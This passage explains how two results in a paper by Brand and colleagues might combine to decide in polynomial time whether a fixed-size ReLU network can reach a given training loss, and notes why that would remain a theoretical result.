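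Two parts of Brand and colleagues' paper together suggest that an algorithm can also decide in polynomial time whether some weights of a fixed-size ReLU network reach a given loss. First, their method of listing patterns group by group works even if hidden units feed several others, so the number of guesses is polynomial for any fixed network. Each guess leaves a system of polynomial inequalities in a fixed number of unknown weights. Second, to show that fixed-size networks of linear units are trainable, the paper uses a classical result that an algorithm can decide such systems in polynomial time when the number of unknowns and the degree are fixed. The same result would apply to every guess for a ReLU network.

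Brand and colleagues do not combine the two steps, and the full version of their paper still lists the question as open. The combined method would be only a theoretical result, because the general algorithms for polynomial inequalities take time exponential in the number of weights. The best weights for networks with several outputs may also be irrational. There is still no method that, like the two-layer search, needs only convex programs once the patterns are fixed.
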